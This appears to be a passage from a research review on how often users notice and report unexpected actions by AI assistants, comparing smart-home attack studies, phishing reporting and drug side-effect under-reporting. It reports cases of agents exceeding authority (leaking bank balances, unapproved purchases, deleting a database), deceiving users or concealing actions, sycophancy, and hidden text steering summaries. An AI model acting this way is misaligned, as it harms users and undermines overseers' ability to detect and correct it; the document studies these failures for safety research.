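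*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) avoids that problem by assigning warnings at random. In the study, 2,800 people discussed a real personal dispute with a chatbot that took their side. Warnings about its flattery changed what people thought of the chatbot, but not how much it influenced their sense of being right or their willingness to make amends. Flattery is more comfortable for users than most kinds of slant, and participants in another 2026 experiment, reported by The Transmitter, frequently described flattering models as "objective" or "fair".

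Disclosure sometimes works. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot was less persuasive in a conversation about public policy when people were told beforehand that it was meant to persuade them. This differs from the result for writing assistants, but the tasks and wording also differed, so it isn't clear why this disclosure worked.

In the same experiment, 97.8% of participants who had seen a label identifying the chatbot as AI remembered it, but 29.5% of those who had seen no label also claimed to remember one. If people misremember "Sponsored" links in a similar way, fewer than half of Tang and Sun's participants may really have noticed theirs.

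### Summaries that leave something out

Users may not even notice that a summary was written by an assistant. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), participants saw search pages with AI summaries that stressed either benefits or harms. Some answered incorrectly when asked whether the page had contained an AI summary. One wrote to the researchers afterwards to correct their answer, explaining that they had been concentrating on other parts of the page.

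The summaries people get in ordinary use are probably less slanted than those in experiments. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) checked 41,331 news summaries from three browsers. The summaries removed political bias far more often than they added it, which is reassuring about deliberate slant, but the source articles did not support about 17% of the sentences. Removing bias also changes the article, so a reader who sees a calm summary of an angry, partisan piece may never learn that the original was angry or partisan.

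Even experts have difficulty noticing omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted mistakes. The doctors caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions, and a similar share of the factual errors. Lay users would presumably catch fewer omissions in medical text, because they often don't know what a complete answer should contain. The paper also tested language models as checkers of clinical notes. The models were worse at finding omissions than errors, and none of five kinds of remedy made their detection good enough to use.

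No published experiment seems to have asked lay readers to judge summaries altered by text hidden in the source. The closest evidence comes from the HAT-Lab task, in which few participants noticed invented citations under the mildest warning. Users can at least look up an invented citation. But if hidden text makes an assistant omit a safety warning from its summary of a product page, users would have to read the page themselves to find the warning, even though they asked for a summary to avoid doing so.

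## Noticing misuse of voice assistants, home devices and online accounts

Machines were acting for people at home, and strangers were taking over their accounts, well before chatbots could shop. Studies of smart speakers, connected lamps and hijacked email can't show how often users notice unexpected actions by AI assistants. But one of these studies followed people in their own homes for weeks without telling them that anything would go wrong, unlike the laboratory experiments on AI assistants.

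### What a smart speaker shows and what it keeps

A smart speaker listens for a wake word such as "Alexa". When it detects the word, it lights up, sends the speech that follows to the company's servers and carries out the command. Sometimes it mistakes ordinary talk for the wake word and records a conversation not meant for it.

Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, studied these accidental activations by playing television programmes to popular speakers. A camera monitored the activation lights, according to GadgetGuy, an Australian technology site. The lights are a visible cue, but people don't watch their speakers constantly, and they won't see the light if they are in the next room or looking at the television that set the speaker off.

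The study had no human participants, so it measured how often speakers activated by mistake but not how often people would notice. The figure of up to 19 activations a day reported in the press came from a preliminary analysis, which Dubois and colleagues replaced with an improved one in July 2020. Both analyses are now out of date because Amazon and Google have since begun moving their speakers to language models.

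A speaker also leaves a more lasting trace, because the company keeps the recordings and lets the owner play them back. In *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users*, Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues (2019) surveyed 116 owners of Amazon and Google speakers, with questions based on randomly chosen recordings from each person's own device. Almost half had not known that the company stored the recordings permanently and that they could review them. Only a quarter said they had reviewed any, and very few had ever deleted one. Owners could therefore miss an accidental recording even though it was available to review.

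Owners had even less chance of discovering what Amazon did with the recordings, because no light on the speaker could show it. *Feature Creep or Just Plain Creepy?* describes people's surprise when they learned in early 2019 that Amazon employees were analysing some of the recordings.

These surveys cover smart speakers as they were in 2019, but interviews by Zhang, Ma and colleagues have since shown the same problem with the notes that chatbots save.

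### Commands that listeners could not make out

A smart speaker or phone may act on commands from a voice that isn't its owner's, including one in a video. An owner who overhears such a command can cancel it. In 2016, Nicholas Carlini and others at Berkeley and Georgetown tested whether they could disguise commands so that devices still carried them out but people no longer understood them.

Nextgov's *The Demon Voice That Can Control Your Smartphone* (2017) explains that people make out a disguised command more easily if they know one is coming. To avoid priming listeners, the researchers recruited them through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. The commands aimed at commercial assistants were difficult to understand, and listeners could not understand others that the researchers had tailored to a speech-recognition system whose workings they knew.

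The listening test comes closer to measuring whether people can identify a command than whether they notice it. Nextgov compares the sound to the voice of a fearsome demon. Most people who heard that coming from a video would probably notice something odd, even if they didn't realize that their phone had just received a command.

That work is also dated. By 2018, according to Android Police (2018), Carlini and a colleague could hide commands in recordings of music or ordinary speech. If such a recording worked on a device in someone's home, the owner would not hear the "demon voice" of the earlier commands and would have to notice the device's response instead.

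However, Lepori and Firestone (2022) showed that earlier tests had underestimated how much listeners could understand. With more sensitive tasks, people showed some understanding of even those commands that previous work had described as unintelligible. But these listeners were concentrating on the sounds, and someone half-listening to a video while cooking would presumably do worse.

### Simulated attacks in sixteen homes

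The best evidence on people who have not been warned comes from an experiment by Huijts, Haans and colleagues (2023), *User experiences with simulated cyber-physical attacks on smart home IoT*. In the autumn of 2018, they gave 16 Dutch and British households a set of connected devices, including a security camera, a lamp, a loudspeaker, bathroom scales, and a socket with a digital photo frame plugged in. The 31 participants ranged from their early twenties to their seventies, and many understood little about how the devices worked.

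The households had about five weeks to get used to the devices. For roughly the next three weeks, the researchers logged in remotely with the devices' own passwords, as someone who had stolen them might, and triggered unexpected actions. The lamp and the photo frame switched on or off. The speaker announced that the radio was unavailable, or started playing it. The camera's privacy shutter closed and opened. In the app for the scales, a weight disappeared or a false one almost 9 kg too high appeared. The attacks grew more conspicuous over time, and the last ones on the lamp, socket and camera followed a Morse code pattern, which nobody recognised.

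Many attacks went unnoticed. Some people were out or in another room, or could not hear the shutter over the television. Others had programmed the lamp to come on when they arrived home, so they could not tell that it had already been on. Some never opened the app that held the false weight. Couples also had trouble remembering whether they had left a device on or whether their partner had touched it.

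The camera worried participants more than any other device, yet almost no one noticed its shutter move. One man said it would be "really creepy" if the camera suddenly opened, although the researchers had scheduled it to do so several times. Participants trusted the shutter to guarantee their privacy and often did not realise that an intruder could open it.

Budimir, Fontaine and colleagues (2024) published counts from the same experiment in *We Are Not Equipped to Identify the First Signs of Cyber–Physical Attacks*. Of the 144 reports of bad experiences with the devices from the weeks of secret attacks, only seven (4.9%) concerned something the researchers had done. In a separate online study, people who read descriptions of the attacks expected the camera to upset them most, but such expectations are evidently a poor guide to what people notice.

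The 4.9% is a share of reports, not of attacks. Judging by the published schedule, the 16 households were due roughly 180 attacks in that period, so seven reports would be about 4% of the scheduled attacks. That figure doesn't show how often people noticed attacks either, because some attacks failed to run, nobody was present for others, and in later interviews people recalled oddities they had noticed, shrugged off and forgotten.

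#### What people blamed

When participants did notice an attack, they usually called it a bug or blamed the Wi-Fi. "Sometimes technology does weird things," one said. Another assumed that her boyfriend had left the speaker on. A couple who found an unusually high weight in the app wondered whether it dated from when one of them had weighed herself holding a painting.

Before the researchers revealed the attacks, people in two households briefly considered that an outsider might be responsible, and people in two others suspected the research team. None of them firmly concluded that it was a cyber-attack. One couple had mentioned hacking as a risk in several interviews but never suspected it when their devices misbehaved.

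The researchers then told everyone that they had been simulating attacks, without saying what the attacks looked like, and repeated them over about 12 days. Participants noticed more attacks this time, partly because the attacks came about twice as often. Budimir and colleagues counted 73 reports, of which 16 (22%) concerned a planted fault. Those 16 reports amount to about 7% of the roughly 220 scheduled attacks, up from about 4% before the disclosure.

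Participants also began to blame the researchers for ordinary faults, such as a speaker that ignored a command. Huijts and colleagues conclude that the announcement made people more inclined to suspect an attack but no better at recognising one. In signal detection terms, the criterion (c) fell and sensitivity (d′) stayed low. The interviews support this conclusion, but the experiment did not measure c or d′. Participants reported any annoyance, not only suspected attacks, so a false alarm rate cannot be calculated from their reports.

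The experiment probably somewhat understates how well people would notice misuse of devices they had chosen themselves. Participants trusted the researchers, who installed everything, fixed problems and kept the passwords. The attacks were also mild, for ethical reasons. A loudspeaker shouting abuse at night would have been much harder to mistake for bad Wi-Fi, but an intruder who wants to stay hidden has no reason to do that.

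### Households that knew attacks were coming

In *Doing cybersecurity at home*, Vasalou, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested how well people can identify attacks when they are looking for them. In early 2023, ten English households used a heating system that learned what temperature they liked and turned the heating down when electricity was expensive. Nearly all the 18 participants had degrees, and all were comfortable with technology. After about three weeks, they received half an hour of training in spotting attacks. Each household then faced six attacks over four weeks, and the researchers paid £10 for each attack diagnosed.

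The households spotted 48 of the 60 attacks and raised eight false alarms. Because the attacks were so frequent, this is weak evidence about detection in a home where an attack might never happen. Most participants also actively checked for attacks, often daily. Over the weeks, five stopped checking and waited until something felt or sounded wrong. One forgot about the attacks until she "realised the room was cold".

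How many households noticed depended heavily on the kind of attack:

- In the simplest attack, someone entered a series of false low temperatures into the system. The entries stayed in the log, a gauge went into the red, the valve buzzed and the room got cold. Every household noticed.
- In a subtler version, the attacker deleted the false entries from the log but the other signs remained. Households missed only one such attack.
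- In the third attack, the system received false electricity prices for five hours. The gauge looked normal. Half of the households never noticed, and only three noticed both times.

Three participants noticed the low temperatures during the price attack but decided that the system was reacting sensibly to expensive electricity. One attributed the temperatures to "the logic of the AI". Users could not explain a misbehaving lamp this way, but the heating system was supposed to make its own decisions, so an odd decision could seem sensible. Participants who didn't know what electricity normally cost had no way to tell whether the system was responding correctly.

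Participants again found it easier to notice an attack than to identify it. They could answer a few questions in a separate tool, which then gave the type of attack. They reached the right answer in 90% of cases of the simplest attack, but the wrong one in 60% of cases of the other attacks. In about a third of attacks, they pressed the reset button before diagnosing the attack. Resetting was a reasonable way to restore the heating, but it didn't correct the false prices.

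### Hijacked accounts and infected devices

Other people may notice that an account has been hijacked before its owner does, because the hijacker acts where the owner isn't looking. Shay, Ion and colleagues surveyed 294 people for *My religious aunt asked why I was trying to sell her viagra* (2014), and 30% had had an email or social networking account accessed without permission. The title quotes one of these victims and shows how an owner can find out from someone else. The hijacker used the account to advertise Viagra, and the aunt asked about the advert she received.

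The victim needed no technical knowledge because the aunt noticed the problem. The survey leaves out hijackings that nobody discovered, so the true share may have been higher than 30%. According to Dark Reading's *Google Study Finds Widespread Account Hijacking*, almost half of respondents said they suffered no real harm, yet all but seven described strong negative feelings such as anger, fear or embarrassment. By contrast, the participants in the sixteen homes mostly found the attacks funny or interesting once they knew about them.

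Other people are most likely to alert an account owner to a hijacking when the hijacker sends messages they can see. Slate (2014) describes a study by Google and the University of California, San Diego, that separated automated hijackings, which send huge volumes of spam, from rarer and more damaging ones carried out by hand. Many people receive the spam and can complain, but they see no sign of a hijacker who only reads the inbox for bank details. The most harmful intrusions may therefore be among the slowest to be discovered.

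Owners have even fewer signs to notice when malicious software infects a device and uses it to attack other people's systems. The device may still work normally, so its owner depends on someone else to notify them. Vasalou and colleagues summarise two studies of how people respond to these notices. Rodriguez and colleagues found in 2022 that people tended to ignore them at first. Just over half needed more than one notice, and 11% received ten or more. Bouwmeester and colleagues found in 2021 that most people failed to complete the steps their internet provider sent them for dealing with an infected device.

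Some of the ignored notices may have been hard to act on. Providers often can't say which device is infected, partly because of data protection rules, so a household may have to work out whether it is the camera, the printer or the television. These studies cover connected home devices, so they do not show how aware people are of an infected personal computer, which may slow down or show pop-ups.

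### Whether people suspect misuse last

The table compares the cases. In several, nobody recorded how users first explained what had happened.

| Case | Available cue | Delay before discovery | First explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental speaker activation | Light | Seconds, or never discovered | Not measured |
| Stored voice recordings | List in the owner's account | Possibly years | None, as many owners did not know of them |
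| Disguised voice command | Odd sound, then the device's response | Immediate, or never discovered | Not measured |
| Secret attacks in homes | Light, sound or a changed setting | Moments to weeks | Fault, Wi-Fi, oneself or a housemate |
| Heating attacks after training | Log, gauge, cold room, buzzing | Often until the next check | An attack, or the system's own logic |
| Hijacked account | Question from a contact | Until someone asks | Not measured, but misuse is fairly obvious |
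| Infected home device | Notice from outside | Often several notices | Not measured |

Only the study of sixteen homes directly tests the idea that people blame a malfunction or themselves before they suspect misuse, and its results support the idea well. The idea is also consistent with interviews by Seymour and colleagues, in which students often blamed their own prompts when Copilot gave odd results.

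But blaming a malfunction was usually correct. During the secret attacks, 137 of the 144 reported problems had nothing to do with the researchers, so a participant who always blamed a fault would have been right 95% of the time. This habit is harmful only when someone deliberately disguises an attack as a fault.

People can suspect an attack before they suspect a fault. In the heating study, participants who had training and a payment for each attack suspected attacks readily, sometimes when the valve was only buzzing. When a hijacked account sends adverts for Viagra, Wi-Fi trouble can't explain them, and an owner who knows she didn't send them has few explanations left besides misuse. People seem to choose the most familiar cause that could have produced what they saw, which is often but not always a fault.

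After they learned of the attacks, some participants in the sixteen homes worked out a rule for telling attacks from glitches. They suspected an attack if a device started by itself and a glitch if it failed to respond to a command. The rule worked because the researchers never made a device fail to respond, but a real intruder could. Someone who applied this rule to an AI assistant might suspect an extra message but dismiss a missing safety warning as an ordinary mistake.

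### Where the comparison with AI assistants breaks down

A lamp is either on or off, and its owner knows what should cause each state. Normal behavior is harder to define for the heating system, whose temperatures were meant to vary. Several participants struggled to tell a normal change from an attack, even though they could inspect the system's settings and log. It is harder still to define for an AI assistant, which may carry out the same task differently every time, so its user has no fixed baseline.

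A misused smart lamp may switch on when nobody has asked it to do anything, but an AI assistant's unexpected actions usually happen during a task the user requested. This makes them easier to excuse. If a user asks an assistant to buy her sister a teapot and it also messages the sister about teapots, the message is obviously related to the request, while a radio that starts playing at bedtime has no such connection. Unlike a lamp, an assistant can also describe the message as a helpful extra step, and a hijacked assistant can lie about it.

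Other people may also be less likely to notice an assistant's unexpected actions. The aunt asked her question because the advert was so out of character. But an assistant that has read the user's emails can write a plausible message in her style about something she is really doing, and her sister might just answer it. Warnings about logins from unfamiliar devices may not help either, because the assistant often works through the user's own account with her permission.

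People read an AI assistant's answers and use the results, so they have more chances to come across something wrong than they do with a home device such as a lamp or camera.

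## How users discover unexpected actions in everyday life

Shane Mac, who runs a startup, learned from an employee that one of his AI agents had posted his bank balances in a company chat. He used two agents from SpaceXAI. One, which he called Personal CFO, could read his bank accounts, and the other, Chief of Staff, had access to his company's Slack, a workplace messaging service. In a Wall Street Journal story that Mint republished, Mac says the employee sent him a "heads up" with a screenshot showing his checking and savings balances, the costs of a house project, and his regular payments for Netflix and car insurance.

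Mac had thought his personal and work agents were separate, so he had little reason to look for his bank details on Slack. He later wrote that the agent had confused chat groups with similar names and "handled an ambiguous instruction badly". The product team told him they had fixed the problem.

### Clues from outside the assistant

Annica Benning, who works in communications, learned of an unexpected purchase from a confirmation email. She had returned a swimsuit and asked her agent, made by a startup called Instinct, to suggest alternatives. It sent her a link to approve a bikini. She says she never approved it, but she got the confirmation email anyway and could not cancel the order. She thinks this happened because the agent asks for approval before charging a credit card, and this purchase used store credit. The story includes no reply from Instinct.

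On another occasion, the same agent itself told her in its closing message that it had gone ahead and booked a restaurant. The message was accurate, and knowing she had other plans that night was enough for her to spot the problem.

A third case is disputed. The Korea Herald reports that a user of Google's Gemini was discussing an imaginary smuggling trip to China when Gemini texted a colleague at dawn. The user had not meant to send anything and was not close to the colleague. Other people, mostly with Android phones, then described unintended texts and phone calls. Google replied that the user may have answered "yes" when Gemini asked whether to send the message.

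Both accounts could be true, since someone absorbed in an invented story might answer "yes" without realising the question was about a real message. The article doesn't say what first alerted the user or reproduce the conversation, which might settle the matter.

In September 2026, Meta's agent Muse accepted a $600 offer for a keyboard that the technology reviewer Matt Robb was selling, and gave the buyer Robb's pickup address. According to a report by Mint, Robb had believed that Muse would still ask him to approve offers. He later realised that he had chosen "Always" when it asked for permission. The report doesn't say how he learned of the sale. Meta said that Muse had not breached any privacy controls and that it would make the permission prompt clearer.

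Mac and Benning found out through a colleague and an email, much as the owner of the hijacked account found out through her aunt. An inbox search or a saved note would not have given them such a clue.

Users can also catch mistakes about things they know well. When Muse organised a 13th birthday party for Shalini Dinesh's son, it merged two guests with the same first name into one. Dinesh double-checked the list and corrected it, which only required knowing who her son's friends were.

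Programmers sometimes discover an unexpected action because something is missing. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, lists a July 2026 report by software engineer Bruno Lemos that an OpenAI model deleted his live database after he asked it to create sample data for testing. OpenAI later acknowledged reports of unauthorised deletions and said it was adding safeguards.

### What forum posts describe

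Mittal and colleagues collected far more reports of failures from Reddit than any news story contains. They gathered 163,487 posts from eight communities, dated January 2025 to June 2026, and a language model labelled 4,367 of them (2.7%) as describing at least one failure. The posts also include tutorials, product news and general opinions, so the 2.7% is not a failure rate.

The researchers accepted only labels to which the model assigned fairly high confidence. In a check against human labels on 95 posts, about 95% of the model's labels were right, but it missed about a third of the failures that people found. Because the model had already flagged most of those posts, it may have missed a larger share of the failures in the full collection.

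Acting outside the task accounts for 7.5% of the failures. Several of the other 22 kinds of failure are closely related to it, such as taking a hard-to-reverse step without asking or bypassing a security control. Together, failures in which an agent exceeded its authority make up about 14% of the total.

Nearly three-quarters of the 4,367 posts came from three communities that are mostly about coding tools. The researchers also looked for communities about using agents for research, writing and office work, but found only small and mostly inactive ones. Lay users may discuss their experiences elsewhere, or not at all.

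For a survey, the researchers had a model turn groups of real posts into short scenarios, which suggest how people discover unexpected actions. In one, the user opened a file that the agent claimed to have written and found it empty. In another, a routine audit revealed that an agent had been recording refunds without paying them. Some details are invented, so the scenarios illustrate kinds of clues but are not evidence that these particular events happened.

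In one scenario about leaked information, a user asks an assistant to convert a scanned contract into text, and a stranger's name, address and phone number appear in the middle. The user notices at once, but the stranger would not know about the leak. Mac would have been equally unaware if his employee had kept quiet.

### Judging what is easy to notice

The 73 people who took the survey were experienced users, most of whom worked with agents every day. Of these, 45% worked in software engineering and 32% in research, and nearly all had a university degree. Each person read descriptions of five kinds of failure and rated how serious each kind was and how easy it was to notice.

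Participants strongly tended to rate more serious failures as harder to notice. Across the 23 kinds of failure, the correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was ρ = −0.61, where −1 means the two rankings are exactly opposite and 1 means they are identical. Participants rated both bypassing a security control and taking a consequential step without asking as serious and hard to notice.

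But these are ratings, not tests of noticing, and in 178 of the 365 the participant had not knowingly experienced the failure and was guessing. People who had only imagined a failure generally rated it as more serious and harder to notice than people who had experienced it. Kinds of failure that few participants had experienced would therefore tend to get higher ratings for seriousness and lower ratings for ease of noticing, which may explain part of the correlation.

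People with experience knew only of the failures they had noticed, so they probably overestimated how easy such failures are to notice.

Participants' memories were also a poor guide to which failures they had experienced. Only 36 of the 73 recalled a specific failure unprompted, and how often they mentioned each kind had almost no correlation with how many participants later recognised it from experience (ρ = −0.06). The ranking of failures on Reddit was also nearly uncorrelated with recognition (ρ = 0.03). However, only 14 to 17 people rated each kind, and these small samples probably made any real relationship look weaker.

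### What users did after a failure

Participants also described how they had recovered from each failure, or would recover, and what they would change afterwards. The most common lasting change, at 36% of those described, was to the instructions they gave the agent. They tended to restrict what an agent could do without asking if it had exceeded its authority, and more often decided to check its work themselves if it had given a false account of that work.

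One participant listed every change the agent had made, discarded them all and redid the job by hand. After that, they always reviewed the changes instead of trusting the agent's summary. Another stopped an agent that kept expanding the task, did not use its work, and started setting limits on time and scope. Both rated the failure as slight or not serious at all and were willing to delegate again.

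These low ratings are surprising given how much work the failures wasted. Experienced users may come to see cleaning up after an agent as a normal part of using one. If so, severity ratings would understate the harm failures do them, and people who rate a failure as trivial may see little reason to mention it to anyone.

Most of these remedies would be harder for lay users. A programmer can usually list an agent's changes to a file and restore the old version. But Benning could not cancel the bikini order, and Mac could not undo the disclosure of his bank balance to his employees. Anyone can reword an instruction, but nothing outside the model enforces the new wording.

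### Nearly 700 incidents on X

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy research organisation, searches posts on X for incidents of AI scheming. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) reports that the Centre found nearly 700 between October 2025 and March 2026. The paper defines scheming as covertly pursuing goals that conflict with what the user or developer wants, but its count also includes cases with only one of these elements, such as an agent openly ignoring an instruction.

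The researchers searched for posts that mentioned AI together with either a word suggesting scheming or an expression of shock, fear or surprise. Each post also had to include an image or a link to a shared conversation. The researchers used one language model to remove clearly irrelevant posts and another, Claude Opus 4.6, to score the evidence in the remaining posts and their screenshots from 0 to 9. They kept posts that scored at least 5 and merged reports of the same event.

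| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

A score of 5 means the post gives clear evidence, such as a screenshot, and scheming is a more likely explanation than ordinary error. The evidence may still be partial, the behaviour minor, or the poster's credibility in some doubt. About three-quarters of the incidents (516 of 698) scored exactly 5, so most of the total depends on judgements near the cut-off.

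To check the scoring, two people and nine language models rated the same 52 posts. The two people agreed at 0.70, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with their combined score at 0.77. This comparison favours the model, because a combined score usually contains less individual error than one person's, and because the researchers chose the model that did best on these posts. The researchers investigated the background of some cases, but did not routinely ask posters for more information.

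The clues varied widely across incidents. One user became suspicious when a Gemini response included the words "Since you've worked with Alembic", because the user had not mentioned Alembic, a software tool, in that conversation. In the highest-scoring incident, an agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer who had rejected its code. The volunteer documented the attack himself, and the owner later shared the instructions given to the agent.

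Some users discovered the problem only when the chatbot admitted it. Over several months, xAI's Grok told one user that people were reviewing her suggested edits to Grokipedia, the company's online encyclopaedia, but no such review existed. After Grok admitted this, she posted that she "got played", according to Common Dreams, an American news site.

A chatbot's confession is weak evidence on its own, because models often agree with whatever a user suggests. In the survey by Mittal and colleagues, 15 of 17 people had encountered an agent that gave way to a user's view despite evidence against it. A chatbot might therefore admit to a deception that never happened, so an empty file or a missing payment is better evidence.

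Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase, while posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold. The researchers acknowledge that agents may have misbehaved more often, but that people may also have used them more or posted better evidence.

The Centre has continued the work as the Loss of Control Observatory. According to the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), the Observatory counted more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June. Eastern Eye (2026) reports that the total for the year is more than 1,600 and that software developers posted most of them.

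### Incidents that developers found

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, keeps a smaller collection of cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. The collection, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 cases, none taken from ordinary users' posts. Eighteen come from METR's own tests, and AI companies shared another two anonymously. A language model found the other 24 in documents that Anthropic and OpenAI published.

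METR believes most of those 24 occurred during real use. It rates each incident on how far the agent exceeded its task and how much the agent did to conceal this. Each rating has four levels, and another model ranks the cases within each level. Some of the company documents contain few details about what happened, which makes these ratings less certain.

In five of the 44 incidents, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. The agent did not effectively disable monitoring or erase the evidence from its logs in any of the incidents, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. But an incident in which the agent erased the evidence would be unlikely to appear in the collection, and METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or not disclosed much more severe incidents.

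METR's collection is more useful for showing what developers can find when they have access to logs, whereas Mac and Benning had no team to read their agents' logs.

### Why these collections give no noticing rate

Someone has to notice an unexpected action before it can appear in any of these collections. The collections of posts also depend on that person deciding to write about it in public. The number of incidents in such a collection is therefore

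C = N × p × q

where N is the number of unexpected actions, p is the noticing rate, and q is the share of noticed actions that people post in a form the researchers can find. The collection reveals only C. If users noticed half of all such actions and posted one in a hundred of those, 698 incidents would imply about 140,000 actions. If they noticed one in twenty and posted one in a thousand, the same count would imply about 14 million. These rates are invented, but nothing in the collection rules out either pair.

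The same problem affects trends in reported incidents. The number of reports would rise 4.9-fold if the number of unexpected actions doubled, the share that users noticed rose by 40%, and the share of noticed actions that they posted rose by 75%. If people were also using agents for twice as many tasks, agents would be misbehaving no more often per task.

Collections also distort how common different kinds of action seem. Suppose assistants made 1,000 unwanted purchases and 1,000 unwanted searches of people's inboxes. If users noticed 90% of the purchases and 3% of the searches, and posted about the same share of each, the collection would contain 30 purchases for every search. In the survey by Mittal and colleagues, participants reported more experience of the kinds of failure they considered easier to notice (ρ = 0.46), which may reflect this effect.

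Search terms narrow the selection further. Zhang and colleagues studied agents that operate web browsers by searching Reddit for the agents' names and words including "mistake" and "fault". They kept 221 of 1,850 posts. Users who consider an unexpected action normal are unlikely to describe it as a mistake. On X, the requirement for an image or a shared conversation favours actions visible on screen. Benning could have posted her confirmation email, but it would probably have scored below 5 because it didn't show what the agent did.

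The people who post are also not typical users. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that technology professionals and AI enthusiasts are overrepresented on X, that less technical users may not recognise an incident as noteworthy, and that confidentiality prevents some professionals from sharing what they see. News stories are biased towards striking events and people willing to be named. Mac, who runs a startup, and Robb, who reviews technology for a living, are not typical users either.

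To calculate how often users notice unexpected actions, researchers would need to know what assistants did when nobody complained. Companies could supply this information from their logs, or researchers could deliberately introduce harmless unexpected actions during ordinary use, as Huijts and colleagues did with lamps and cameras.

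## Whether users report what they notice

Users who notice an unexpected action can often deal with it themselves. For example, if an assistant adds a second teapot to a user's shopping basket, she can remove it and carry on without reporting it to the company that made the assistant.

Users who notice an unexpected action may not report it. They may doubt that anything went wrong, or think it was their own fault. They may not know where to send a report, or may find reporting too much trouble. A report might also expose their emails to strangers, and they may expect no reply.

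No company that makes AI assistants appears to have released data on how often users report the unexpected actions they notice. The published figures are broader and measure how often people rate an assistant's answers or complain about them.

### How often users give feedback

*UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examined logs of 40,000 sessions that users of a popular Chinese assistant had agreed to share. Users clicked "dislike" 65 times, about once every 600 sessions. They also typed 199 complaints to the assistant, reworded requests 4,773 times and repeated requests 10,337 times.

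Some users who repeated a request may have wanted only another version of the answer. The 199 complaints are clearer evidence, because anyone who types a complaint has noticed something they didn't like. Even if every press of the dislike button accompanied one of these complaints, about two-thirds of the complaints would have come without a press. Those users told the assistant they were unhappy but did not use the button that would have told the company, so the company will learn of their complaints only if someone examines the logs.

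Feedback is also rare in other products. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 developers who used an in-house coding assistant, Cider Chat, for nine weeks. *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026) covers students of English who could like or dislike an AI tool's comments on their grammar. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites WildFeedback, a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations.

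| Product | Kind of feedback | How common |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese assistant | Dislikes | 0.16% of sessions |
| Cider Chat | Likes and dislikes | 2% of conversations |
| Grammar tool | Likes and dislikes | 3% of comments viewed |
| ChatGPT | Remarks typed in the chat | 4% of conversations |

These rates measure different things, so they can't show which users are most willing to complain. They also don't measure how often users report faults, since most of the sessions without feedback may have gone well.

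The feedback companies do receive is mostly positive. The students liked 92% of the grammar comments they rated. They disliked 45, and the researchers list a reason for 22 of those. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that about three-quarters of a large sample of ratings for Anthropic's assistant Claude in October and November 2024 were positive, but cautions that people who rate answers are a self-selected group.

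### Reporting suspicious emails at work

Reporting is easier to measure when researchers plant something people should report. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, did this with phishing emails, which impersonate a trusted sender to steal passwords or spread harmful files. Over 15 months, a large company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees, from accountants to shop staff. It also added a button to its email program that let employees report suspicious messages. The employees knew that the company ran such exercises but did not know about the study.

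About 29% of the employees (4,260) reported at least one email. Together, they reported 9.4% of the simulated emails, clicked on 5.7%, and did neither with about 85%. Many employees may have recognised an email as phishing and deleted it, but the company did not record which emails they opened, so the study can't show how many noticed but did not report. Two-thirds of the employees saw a warning above every simulated email, which may have prompted some reports.

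About 10% of reports arrived within five minutes of the email's delivery, 20% within 15 minutes, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Employees kept reporting at a steady rate throughout the 15 months, although 90% of those who reported anything sent six reports or fewer.

Lain and colleagues put the accuracy of the reports at 68%, or 79% if reports of ordinary spam count as correct. Those figures appear to include the simulated emails, which users were always right to report. Of the 7,191 reports of other emails, 3,531 were about harmless messages and 2,371 were about spam or unwanted newsletters, so only about 18% were about something malicious. The reports from the last five months still led the researchers to 252 real phishing campaigns.

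Office workers who frequently used computers reported 22% of the simulated emails they received, compared with 10% for employees who rarely used computers and 8% for those, such as shop staff, who mostly used one specialised program. Lay users of AI assistants probably resemble the latter two groups more than the frequent users, and most have neither an IT department nor a reporting button advertised by their employer.

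Some employees entered a password or took a similarly dangerous step, and the company did not then tell them about the exercise. Only 6% of them reported the email immediately. The others may not have realised what they had done, or may have been too embarrassed to say so.

A low reporting rate can still be enough to reveal an attack on many people. If each affected person independently has a probability r of reporting, the chance that at least one of n people reports is

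1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

At the employees' rate of 9.4%, 30 affected people would produce at least one report about 95% of the time. If r were only 0.16%, the share of the Chinese assistant's sessions with a dislike, the chance would be about 5%. The formula also requires that each person has something to notice. If an assistant silently omits a warning from a summary, r may be close to zero for everyone, and adding users will hardly raise the chance of a report.

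Phishing reports are also easy to combine, because many employees receive nearly the same email. A hijacked shopping assistant might buy a teapot for one user and a lamp for another, and a company could receive both complaints without realizing they had the same cause.

### Side effects that nobody reports

Medicine has relied on voluntary reports for much longer. Once a drug is on sale, regulators learn about many of its side effects from doctors, pharmacists and patients who choose to report them. Researchers can estimate how many side effects go unreported by searching for them independently, for example in a hospital's patients, and checking how many were reported.

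Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that estimated what share of side effects went unreported. The median estimate was 94%, and the middle half ranged from 82% to 98%. In 19 studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85%.

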